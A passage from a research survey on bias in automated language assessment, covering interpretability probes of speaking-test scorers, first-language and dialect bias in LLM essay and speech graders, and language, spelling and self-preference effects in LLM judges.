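The direction may also be wrong. A classifier's direction is the one that best separates the groups, and it can tilt away from the concept to reduce the effect of unrelated variation. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on images with a known concept added, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. The classifier directions separated the images better, but the difference between the two groups' average activations was closer to the true direction. Whisper's high accuracy for Dutch therefore doesn't guarantee that its CAV points the right way.

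That accuracy may be inflated as well, because Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same speakers they had used to train the classifier. With 2,048 activations and only 1,657 speakers, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. They added a penalty that limits this, but some of Whisper's advantage over the smaller BERT layers could still come from its size. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the balanced accuracy was 89% for Gujarati but only 65% for Italian, although the Italian group was smaller and should have been at least as easy to separate by chance. Testing the classifier on new speakers would settle the question.

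A concept activation vector (CAV) assumes that one straight direction can represent a concept. This could fail if, for example, Dutch speakers with strong and weak accents formed separate clusters, with other speakers between them. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar) drops this assumption and allows a concept's examples to be scattered across several clusters.

### Sparse autoencoders

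Large networks often represent many concepts in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list with a limited number of non-zero entries, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to something more specific than a single activation does.

Labroo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all four layers, looked for CAVs in the longer lists, and converted the directions back to the original space. First languages became easier to find, and no classifier gave nearly everyone the same answer any more. But the measured influence mostly weakened. For Dutch, $B$ rose from 0.52 to 0.92 in BERT's second layer and stayed at 0.96 in Whisper's earlier layer.

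The results for proficiency itself make it doubtful that the autoencoder simply removed proficiency from the Dutch direction. In Whisper's later layer, $B$ for level B1 or above moved from 0.88 to 1.01, as if being better at English no longer raised the score. Labroo and colleagues explain that an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not specifically to preserve the direction that affects the score. They suggest training future versions to preserve the score too.

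Some of the gain in accuracy may also come simply from BERT's second layer growing from 20 numbers to 80, since a classifier separates groups more easily with more numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders gave no improvement over ordinary classifiers on more than 100 datasets.

### Removing the information

A more direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove it and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how such removal affected BERT's ability to predict words. They trained a classifier to find a grammatical property in BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifier had used, and repeated both steps until no classifier could find the property.

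A classifier could tell from BERT's internal representations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Deleting part-of-speech information cut it to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could find a property was not significantly related to how much deleting it reduced BERT's accuracy.

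Deletion can remove more information than intended. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found two newer methods more precise than the original.

Even precise deletion could mislead in a speaking test. Suppose a researcher deletes the direction between the average activations of Dutch and other speakers in BERT's last hidden layer. The two averages become equal, so by the earlier equation both groups get the same average score. The 0.82-point gap that examiners found would disappear from the machine's scores, whether or not the scorer had been fair. To avoid this, the researcher would need to find the direction using speakers with equally good English.

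In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard a consistent change in output as evidence that the direction has a causal influence. But they warn that steering may alter several features at once and that a direction found in one set of data may not work in another. If steering towards "Dutch" raised a candidate's score, the cause could still be better grammar or vocabulary that the direction also encoded.

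## Language models as scorers of non-native writing and speech

The scorers in the last section learned to grade from examiners' marks, but a large language model can grade from a rubric alone. Its training text includes people's opinions of how others write and speak, so its scores may reflect common attitudes to non-native language.

### TOEFL essays from eleven first languages

The most detailed evidence on writing comes from John Maurice Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gayed trained Gemma-3-27B, a model that anyone can download, on 480 scored TOEFL essays about two topics. He then used it to score 12,100 other TOEFL essays on eight new topics, with 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 first languages.

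The change of topic made little difference, with the model and the human raters agreeing on the band for between 76.8% and 80.5% of the essays on each topic. The public version of these essays gives human scores only in three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model scored in half-point steps, so Gayed could compare its scores for essays that raters had put in the same band.

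Within every band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The average gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The last column of this table shows how far each language's essays scored, on average, from other essays in the same band, in standard deviations of the model's scores.

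| First language | Rated low by people | Rated high by people | Model's score relative to the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4% | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| French | 5.7% | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 8.2% | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 14.9% | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 8.5% | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 26.9% | 18.1% | −0.24 |
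| Japanese | 21.2% | 17.1% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 15.4% | 23.0% | −0.34 |

These gaps can change a writer's result. The model placed 52% of low-band essays by European writers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian writers.

The number of training essays from each language group does not explain the pattern. Of the 480 essays, Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model's scores were low for one group and high for the other.

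Gayed also criticises a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. They trained the model on essays about the same topics by speakers of the same four languages, so the test could not show how it would score essays on unfamiliar topics or by speakers of other languages. They also compared language groups without separating proficiency levels, and some combinations of language and level had as few as four essays. Even so, their model also inflated German speakers' scores the most, to 0.29 standard deviations above the raters' scores.

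### Bias or better essays

Gayed offers two explanations but cannot decide between them. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that have nothing to do with quality, or the European writers' essays may have been better than the East Asian writers' essays in the same band, since each band covers a wide range.

The table offers some support for the second explanation. Across the 11 languages, the model's relative score correlates at 0.94 with the share of essays that people rated high. Wide bands would produce this kind of pattern, since a medium essay from a strong group is more likely to be near the top of its band.

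If scores within each language follow a bell curve, the published shares imply that the European writers' medium essays were better by about 0.10 points on the raters' scale, which would explain part of the observed 0.33-point gap. Random error in the raters' scores adds to the expected gap, as it did in the older ETS speaking data. With a reliability of 0.8, the total expected gap would be about 0.16 points, or half of the observed gap.

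Other comparisons in Gayed's data suggest that wide bands are not the whole explanation. Italian and Korean speakers had fairly similar shares of low and high essays, but their relative scores differed by 0.33 standard deviations.

The German results are even harder to explain this way. A scorer that pulls everyone towards the middle should give a strong group fewer high marks, and the model did put fewer essays in the high band overall than people did (3,791 against 4,202). It lowered about 97 of the 673 German essays that people had rated high. But it also disagreed with people on 150 German essays they had rated medium, and if it moved at least two thirds of those up, German speakers got more high marks from the model than from people. That is very likely, because most of the model's errors on medium essays were upward.

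So the model probably did favour German speakers relative to the raters. This would be unfair if the raters were right, but they may have undervalued some of the essays. Gayed proposes to settle the question with the raters' original scores, which are not public, or with new independent ratings.

### Why a weaker group can gain

A 2025 study examined German pupils' answers in PISA, an international survey of what 15-year-olds can do. It found that automatic scoring gave pupils who spoke another language at home higher scores than their answers warranted.

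A scorer can do this without using any information about language. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and also, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones. A group that gets 70% of its answers right then receives a score of

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 69\%$$

while a group that gets 50% right receives

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 55\%$$

The stronger group loses one percentage point and the weaker group gains five, because the weaker group has more wrong answers that the scorer can accept by mistake. If pupils who speak another language at home get more answers wrong on average, they will benefit from this kind of error.

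The advantage disappears among answers with the same human mark, because the scorer accepts a fifth of the wrong answers from both groups. Gayed's comparison within bands removes much of this effect. The PISA and TOEFL results can therefore differ in direction without contradicting each other.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the scoring program. Unlike Gayed's model, ETS's older e-rater tended to favour essays from China, according to *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*.

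### The same email in native and non-native Japanese

In the TOEFL data, every writer wrote a different essay, so differences in form and content are mixed together. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used pairs of emails with the same content. Learners of Japanese wrote emails to request a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or to decline a request, and native speakers then rewrote them.

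Each of 1,536 native speakers of Japanese read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, which formed three scales: fluency (fluent, clear and precise), status (intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy and considerate). Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 145 pairs of emails on the same scales, one email at a time.

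People rated the learners' emails 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three scales, and for five of them the gap was largest for fluency and smallest for solidarity. GPT-5.4 came close to the human gaps for fluency (0.95) and status (0.62), but its gap for solidarity was only about 0.22.

Orita and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce native speakers' attitudes in a weaker form. The models' penalty was smaller in rating points, but their ratings were also less spread out than people's. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants needs to know the size of the penalty relative to that spread, which could be as large for the models as for people, or larger.

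Neither the people nor the models received any information about the writers, so the language alone was enough to cause the penalty. Removing names and nationalities from applications would not remove the penalty, and the models' explanations would not reliably reveal it. The explanations often mentioned the writer's language but mentioned competence in at most 11% of cases, even though the models had rated the learners as less competent.

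Some of the penalty is not bias, because the native speakers' versions probably were more fluent, and a language test should reward fluency. Lower ratings for intelligence are much harder to defend when the content is the same. Lower ratings for solidarity are a less clear case, because Japanese has elaborate polite forms, and a learner who chooses the wrong one may sound inconsiderate without meaning to. An employer hiring someone to write to customers might reasonably care about this, but it shouldn't affect how a teacher grades the writer's ideas.

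The models also differed from people in how they rated learners with different first languages (English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish). Human ratings did not differ significantly between these groups on any scale, but the models' ratings differed significantly in 17 of 18 tests, with three tests for each model. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models process the text more finely than people do. However, ratings from individual people contain much more random variation, which makes real differences harder to detect. The analysis also did not adjust for the learners' level of Japanese, so the groups may have differed in proficiency.

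Telling a model about the writer can change the scores it gives. In *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents, with and without demographic details. The details raised the scores of several groups. Some of these details, including religion and socioeconomic status, were simulated, so they could not have carried any information about the quality of the writing.

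### The matched-guise method

Orita and colleagues' experiment is related to the matched-guise test, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to Lambert and colleagues in 1960. In the classic version, listeners hear one bilingual person speak in two languages, believe they are hearing two people, and rate the personality of each. The speaker and the message are the same, so a difference in the ratings must come from attitudes to the languages or to the people who speak them.

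Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models in 2024. They used tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, and they asked a model to complete sentences of the form "A person who says … is …". Then they compared the probability of each trait after the two versions. For a trait such as *lazy*, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

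$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(\text{lazy}\mid \text{African American version}_i)}{P(\text{lazy}\mid \text{standard version}_i)}$$

A value above zero means the model associates laziness more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also used tweets without matched meanings, to reflect the different things people write about in real life.

The models of that time associated African American English with negative traits, although they showed little bias when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly. Hofmann and colleagues called this bias against the dialect covert bias. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

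Newer tests find the same kind of bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models tended to rate the African American English versions higher on negative traits and lower on positive ones. The gaps grew when a model received both versions together.

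This matters for anyone who asks a model to rank candidates instead of scoring them one at a time. When two texts have the same meaning, dialect is the most obvious difference between them. Real candidates' answers also differ in content, so dialect could have a smaller effect on their ranking.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They paired each of 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with a translation into standard German. In one task, a model assigned adjectives to the two writers. In another, it chose, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. A score of 0 meant no preference and 1 meant that every choice followed the stereotype.

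All ten models showed bias in both tasks. For example, they associated dialect writers with adjectives meaning "uneducated". They also associated them with unfriendliness, although German surveys find that people consider dialect speakers friendly.

However, the tasks gave the models almost nothing else to base a choice on, so even a slight preference could decide every case and produce a score near 1. An essay grader has a rubric and much more evidence about quality, so the same preference might change its scores very little.

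Bui et al. and Kondapally et al. both found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann et al. had found less bias when the prompt named race. Developers may have trained models to avoid negative statements about racial groups but not about dialects. In the experiment on adolescents' writing, however, adding demographic details raised scores, so the effect of a label depends on which label it is and on the task.

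### Dialect and learners' errors

A matched-guise result is easier to interpret for a dialect than for a learner's English. African American English and Bavarian have their own consistent grammar, so nobody should conclude that a speaker is less intelligent or educated for using either dialect. Learners' writing contains forms that the learners may want to correct, and a test of English grammar has to take them into account.

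The difference also affects the remedy. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give the African American version of a tweet the same trait scores as the standard version. This reduced the gaps for some traits when the tweets appeared separately, but less consistently when they appeared side by side. Training a grader the same way on learners' essays and corrected versions of them would teach it to ignore grammar. That would be sensible for a history exam but not for a language test, which is meant to assess grammar.

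Some errors should matter very little, even in a language test. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* describes a French essay whose writer regularly put *è* where *e* belonged. A native speaker could easily understand the essay, but the automatic scorer had trouble with it. The spelling error is much like a strong accent that listeners can easily follow.

Researchers could test a language model for first-language bias by changing only the features of a learner's writing that the rubric tells graders to ignore. They might organise the same argument in ways typical of two first languages, and ask experts to confirm that both versions deserve the same mark. If the model still scored the versions differently, a difference in English ability could not explain the gap.

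### Models that grade speech directly

A model that receives only text has no access to the speaker's voice, but the speech recogniser's mistakes can still affect its scores. Audio language models receive the recording, so they can assess pronunciation and fluency, but accent can also affect their scores.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the Linguaskill test. The prompt described six levels of English, labelled A to F, and asked for one letter. Without further training, the model mostly answered C or D. Ma and colleagues therefore also calculated a score from the probability it gave to each letter:

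$$S = \sum_{c} p_c\, s_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of letter $c$ and $s_c$ is its value, from 6 for A to 1 for F. If the model gives a probability of 60% to C (worth 4) and 40% to D (worth 3), the score is 3.6.

On one part of the general English test, this raised the correlation with examiners' scores from 0.18 to 0.37. Over all five parts, the untrained model reached 0.64. Ma and colleagues then trained it on examiners' scores for more than 30,000 tests, and the correlation rose to 0.954. This was slightly higher than the correlation for a scorer that used transcripts (0.942) or an older type of scorer that used audio (0.934).

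| Scorer | Correlation, general English | Correlation, business English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, untrained | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained | 0.934 | 0.922 |
| BERT on transcripts, trained | 0.942 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained | 0.954 | 0.938 |

Other work confirms that training makes a large difference. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026) tested a Qwen audio model on 5,000 learner recordings without training it for the task. On a ten-point scale, its fluency scores were within one point of the human scores 69% of the time. A model can reach that figure by giving nearly everyone the same score if most human scores lie close together. Uehara reports that in another evaluation, Qwen2-Audio's fluency scores correlated with human scores at only 0.05 without such training and at 0.85 with it.

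*Beyond Modality Limitations* (Fang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) combined audio and text and raised the correlation with overall speaking scores from 0.783 to 0.846. The models did well on content and language use, but delivery needed a special training method that started with speech. Delivery includes pronunciation, so accent is most likely to matter in that part of the score.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that pronunciation may strongly influence the overall score. They trained a version of the model only on candidates reading sentences aloud, and its scores for the whole test still correlated at 0.911 with examiners' scores. They see this as a sign that the model could also assess grammar and word choice. But the candidates reading aloud did not choose their own words, so the training scores depended mainly on pronunciation and fluency. A model could do well on the whole test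 by relying on these, because better speakers usually have better pronunciation. It might then underrate a candidate with excellent grammar and a strong accent.

A model can also judge pronunciation by the wrong standard. In *Read to Hear* (2025), language models scored pronunciation from written descriptions of the sounds. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash explained a score by citing errors "compared to a native speaker pronunciation". A test of intelligibility should instead measure whether listeners would understand the words.

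Ma and colleagues do not break down their results by first language or accent, and nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for any other audio language model that grades learners' speech. The high correlations therefore do not directly show whether these graders treat accents fairly. One obstacle to such an analysis is that the public Speak & Improve recordings do not include the speakers' first languages, as *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* points out.

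Experiments on other tasks show that accent can change how audio models respond. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), one model's replies scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness when the speaker had a southern British accent than when the speaker had an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was only 0.14. *VIBE* (2026) found the largest accent effects when models gave advice and the smallest when they reviewed candidates. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to demographic differences but sensitive to language and option order.

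None of these experiments measures bias in grading. A model might give less helpful advice to some speakers and still grade their English fairly, or the reverse.

A direct check would not need many speakers. When a grader's scores correlate at 0.954 with examiners' scores, about 35 speakers of a language are enough to measure the average gap between the two sets of scores to within 0.1 standard deviations. At the new TOEFL's correlation of 0.89, about 85 are needed. Ma and colleagues' general English test set had 1,049 candidates, so if their first languages are on record, Cambridge could probably run this check for several languages with scores it already has. The check would not detect a bias that the examiners share.

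## Experiments on language models that judge other models

When a language model judges another model's answer, no speaker's first language is involved, but two answers with the same content can still differ in language, dialect, spelling, length or phrasing. Any of these could affect the judge the way accent affects a human rater. These differences are easier to test than accent because a researcher can have a program rewrite an answer in another form, check that the content is the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

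### Answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama-3.3-70B and two models trained specifically as judges, on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. In each comparison, the judge had to pick either the correct answer or a wrong one, and the prompt told it to ignore the answers' language.

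When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics and engineering. The lower accuracy makes verdicts on Yoruba answers less reliable, but it doesn't favour either model if both answer in Yoruba.

A preference for a language can appear when the two answers are in different languages. Zhou and colleagues measured it as

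$$P = A_{\text{English}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

where $A_{\text{English}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili. It then picks the English answer in 90% of the first set and 30% of the second, or 60% overall, although English is correct in only half the cases. Weak Swahili alone need not produce this result, since a judge that recognises a wrong English answer can pick the other one without understanding it.

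The judges mostly preferred English answers when the questions were in English. When the questions were in the other language, the results were mixed. Aya-Expanse-32B still preferred English answers for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained as a multilingual judge, almost always preferred answers in the language of the question.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no general preference for English over Chinese. The test used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows an instruction better than the other. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the instructions and answers into Chinese and was told to keep every mistake. Four judges then compared each pair in both languages and both orders, and could declare a tie.

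The judges changed 11% to 14% of their verdicts when the text was in Chinese. Some verdicts would change even without a translation, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. But random changes should mostly cancel out unless the judge was nearly always right at first. The table shows changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, using Yin's figures for accuracy and for changes in correctness. Ties count as wrong.

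| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Right in English, wrong in Chinese | Wrong in English, right in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 6.8% | 3.8% |

All four judges were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate in Chinese. Translation errors could explain part of this drop, but the judges still changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts after Yin removed 19 items that an automatic check had flagged as risky.

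Yin also had the judges compare the better answer in English with its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of these comparisons. When they chose one, it was more often the Chinese version. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest difference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

The two experiments are compatible. A judge can ignore a slight preference only if it is allowed to call a tie. Chinese is also far better represented in training data than Yoruba, the language the judges in the first experiment had the most trouble with.

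*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages. It damaged good answers, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers, and checked whether the judge preferred the originals. The judge did so 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48% of the pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

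A combined score for accuracy and consistency was 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili. KC calls this a gap of 23 points, but it is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. Each language had only ten original answers, so the smaller differences mean little. The damage may also have differed between languages, because one method removed capitalised or name-like words, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters.

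Most published work with LLM judges provides little evidence about this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* counted 650 papers, of which only 33 used judges across several languages or in languages with little training data. Most of those 33 relied on a single judge.

### Whether predictable text explains the preference

A judge might favour English because English text is more predictable to it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

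$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the words or word pieces of the text, and $p$ is the probability the model gives each one based on those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Wataoka and colleagues had found that model judges rate low-perplexity answers more highly than people do, so a preference for English could be one case of a wider preference for predictable text.

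Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing the perplexities of the two answers with the strength of the judge's preference. For M-Prometheus-14B and pairs in English and Chinese, the correlation was between about −0.3 and −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. They then fitted a regression that included both perplexity and language:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta + \sum_n \gamma_n L_n$$

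where $y$ is the preference for the first answer, $\Delta$ is the difference in log perplexity, and $L_n$ is 1 for language pair $n$ and 0 otherwise. If predictability explained everything, the language terms would add nothing. They added a significant amount, especially for Yoruba.

The part of the preference that perplexity doesn't explain may not all come from language itself. To measure perplexity fairly, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, but they couldn't check every rewrite by hand. Errors in the perplexity measure would make part of its effect look like an effect of language, just as ice cream sales can seem to predict drownings even after controlling for temperature, if temperature is measured imprecisely. Perplexity therefore probably explains more of the preference than estimated.

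### Dialect

Dialect text is also less predictable to language models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted standard English questions into several dialects and found that perplexity rose substantially, most for Singaporean English. Models also answered the dialect versions less accurately. If judges prefer predictable text, they should rate an answer in Singaporean English below the same answer in standard English.

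Direct evidence is mixed. Kondapally and colleagues found that bias against African American English grew in side-by-side comparisons, the kind a pairwise judge makes, but their models rated the writer's traits, not the quality of an answer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the opening of a real tweet in African American English, and five preferred a continuation in standard English. A preference about what text should come next may not carry over to grading.

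*The Dialect Tax* (2026) examined reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and then use to score a new model's answers during training. It compared how they scored words found only in standard English and words found only in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English. The reward models mostly gave the dialect words higher scores. Scores for single words may poorly predict scores for whole answers, where grammar also matters, but this result is a reason not to assume that every automatic grader marks dialect down.

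### Spelling errors and false findings of bias

Researchers also use LLM judges to check other models' answers for stereotypes, and misspelled text can distort the results. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, started with 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The questions gave no evidence about either person, so an unbiased answer would name neither. A judge had to label each answer as pointing to the first person, the second or neither.

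Ryu and colleagues then added typing errors, informal spellings or missing punctuation and asked again. The table shows the results with typing errors in about 30% of the words, the level they consider closest to real messages.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
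| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The errors mostly made Llama-3.1-8B report bias where it had found none before. It counted 238 more of the 3,822 answers as biased, a rise of about 6 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the rise was only 0.2 points. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole answer to conclude that the answer names nobody, but may pick a person based on one surviving fragment. They did not check whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype, and a judge may sometimes have matched a misspelled name to one of the options.

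This limits what we can conclude from audits that use a weak judge to look for bias. If people from one group use more unusual spellings, the judge could flag more stereotypes in their text even if it contains no more than other groups' text.

In one condition, Ryu and colleagues replaced fillers such as "lol" with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar". The particles changed 12.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, and the original fillers changed 10.6%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.1% and 1.9%. So when a judge treats dialect differently from edited standard English, the cause may be unusual spelling in general. To separate the effect of dialect from that of spelling, an experimenter would need a third version in misspelled standard English.

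However, the noise experiment didn't test judgments of answer quality, so it can't be used to estimate how much a spelling mistake would hurt a model in a quality comparison. It also doesn't undermine the experiments on translated answers, where the correct answers were known.

### Judges and their own family's answers

Some human raters are more lenient towards speakers who share their language, and a judge might similarly favour phrasing typical of its own model family. A judge may also pick its own answers often because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality. *UDA* (2025) compared judges with one another on a set of difficult prompts and found that some overrated their own answers by up to 90%, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

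Even with a reference judgement, a judge's vote for its own wrong answer may not be a sign of self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at telling right answers to that question from wrong ones, and if it guessed, it would vote for its own answer half the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

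$$\Delta = P(\text{judge votes for its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

with the same correct or better answer as the opponent in both cases. They applied it to 37,448 comparisons from earlier experimental designs. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method had measured.

The self-preference that remained after the control varied widely. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics questions 54% of the time, and 20 percentage points of this remained after the control, but this result is based on only 20 wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B voted for its own wrong answers 28% of the time, which the control reduced to −2 points. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. About half of the tests still showed significant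 self-preference.

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. If some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's own family, the control would also have removed any preference for that family's style.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and every model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The measure of self-preference for an answer is

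$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the judge that wrote it}$$

Both terms refer to the same answer, so a strong model doesn't get a high $D$ just for writing good answers. The average was 1.22 places out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The first two columns of numbers in this table follow from the published values of $D$ and from how often each judge placed its own answer above another.

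| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other judges | Difference ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

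Removing the scoring rubric left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Revealing the authors' names reduced it by 0.09 places on the same questions. The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence they cited. In a second test, which used simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places better than judges from other families did. Combining this with the first result gives a rough idea of how much of the preference belongs to the family. Let $s$ be how much better a judge ranks its own answer than other families' judges do, and let $f$ be the same quantity for the answer by the other model in its family. One of the seven other judges in $D$ comes from the same family, so

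$$s - \frac{f}{7} = 1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s+f}{2} = 1.27$$

provided the family average gives equal weight to both judges and both answers. The solution is about 1.4 places for $s$ and 1.2 for $f$. On average, then, judges favoured their sibling's answers almost as much as their own, which suggests shared style or standards more than recognition of their own text. Both numbers are somewhat too high, because judges from other families also move their own answers up the list and push everyone else's down. Ansari and colleagues caution that a proper separation would need more models per family and repeated answers from each.

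The design uses the other judges as the standard, but a model may rank its own answer higher because it correctly gives weight to something the others miss. Only an independent measure of quality could rule this out, and the planned blind review by doctors was incomplete.

Stricter scoring rules don't reliably prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used HealthBench, a medical test graded on many specific criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. The bias was smaller on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

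### Length and elaboration

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, so a fair test of length bias has to add length without adding content. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements so that they knew exactly how good each one was. They added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the answers, both good and bad. Each set had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct, and fifteen judges compared them in pairs.

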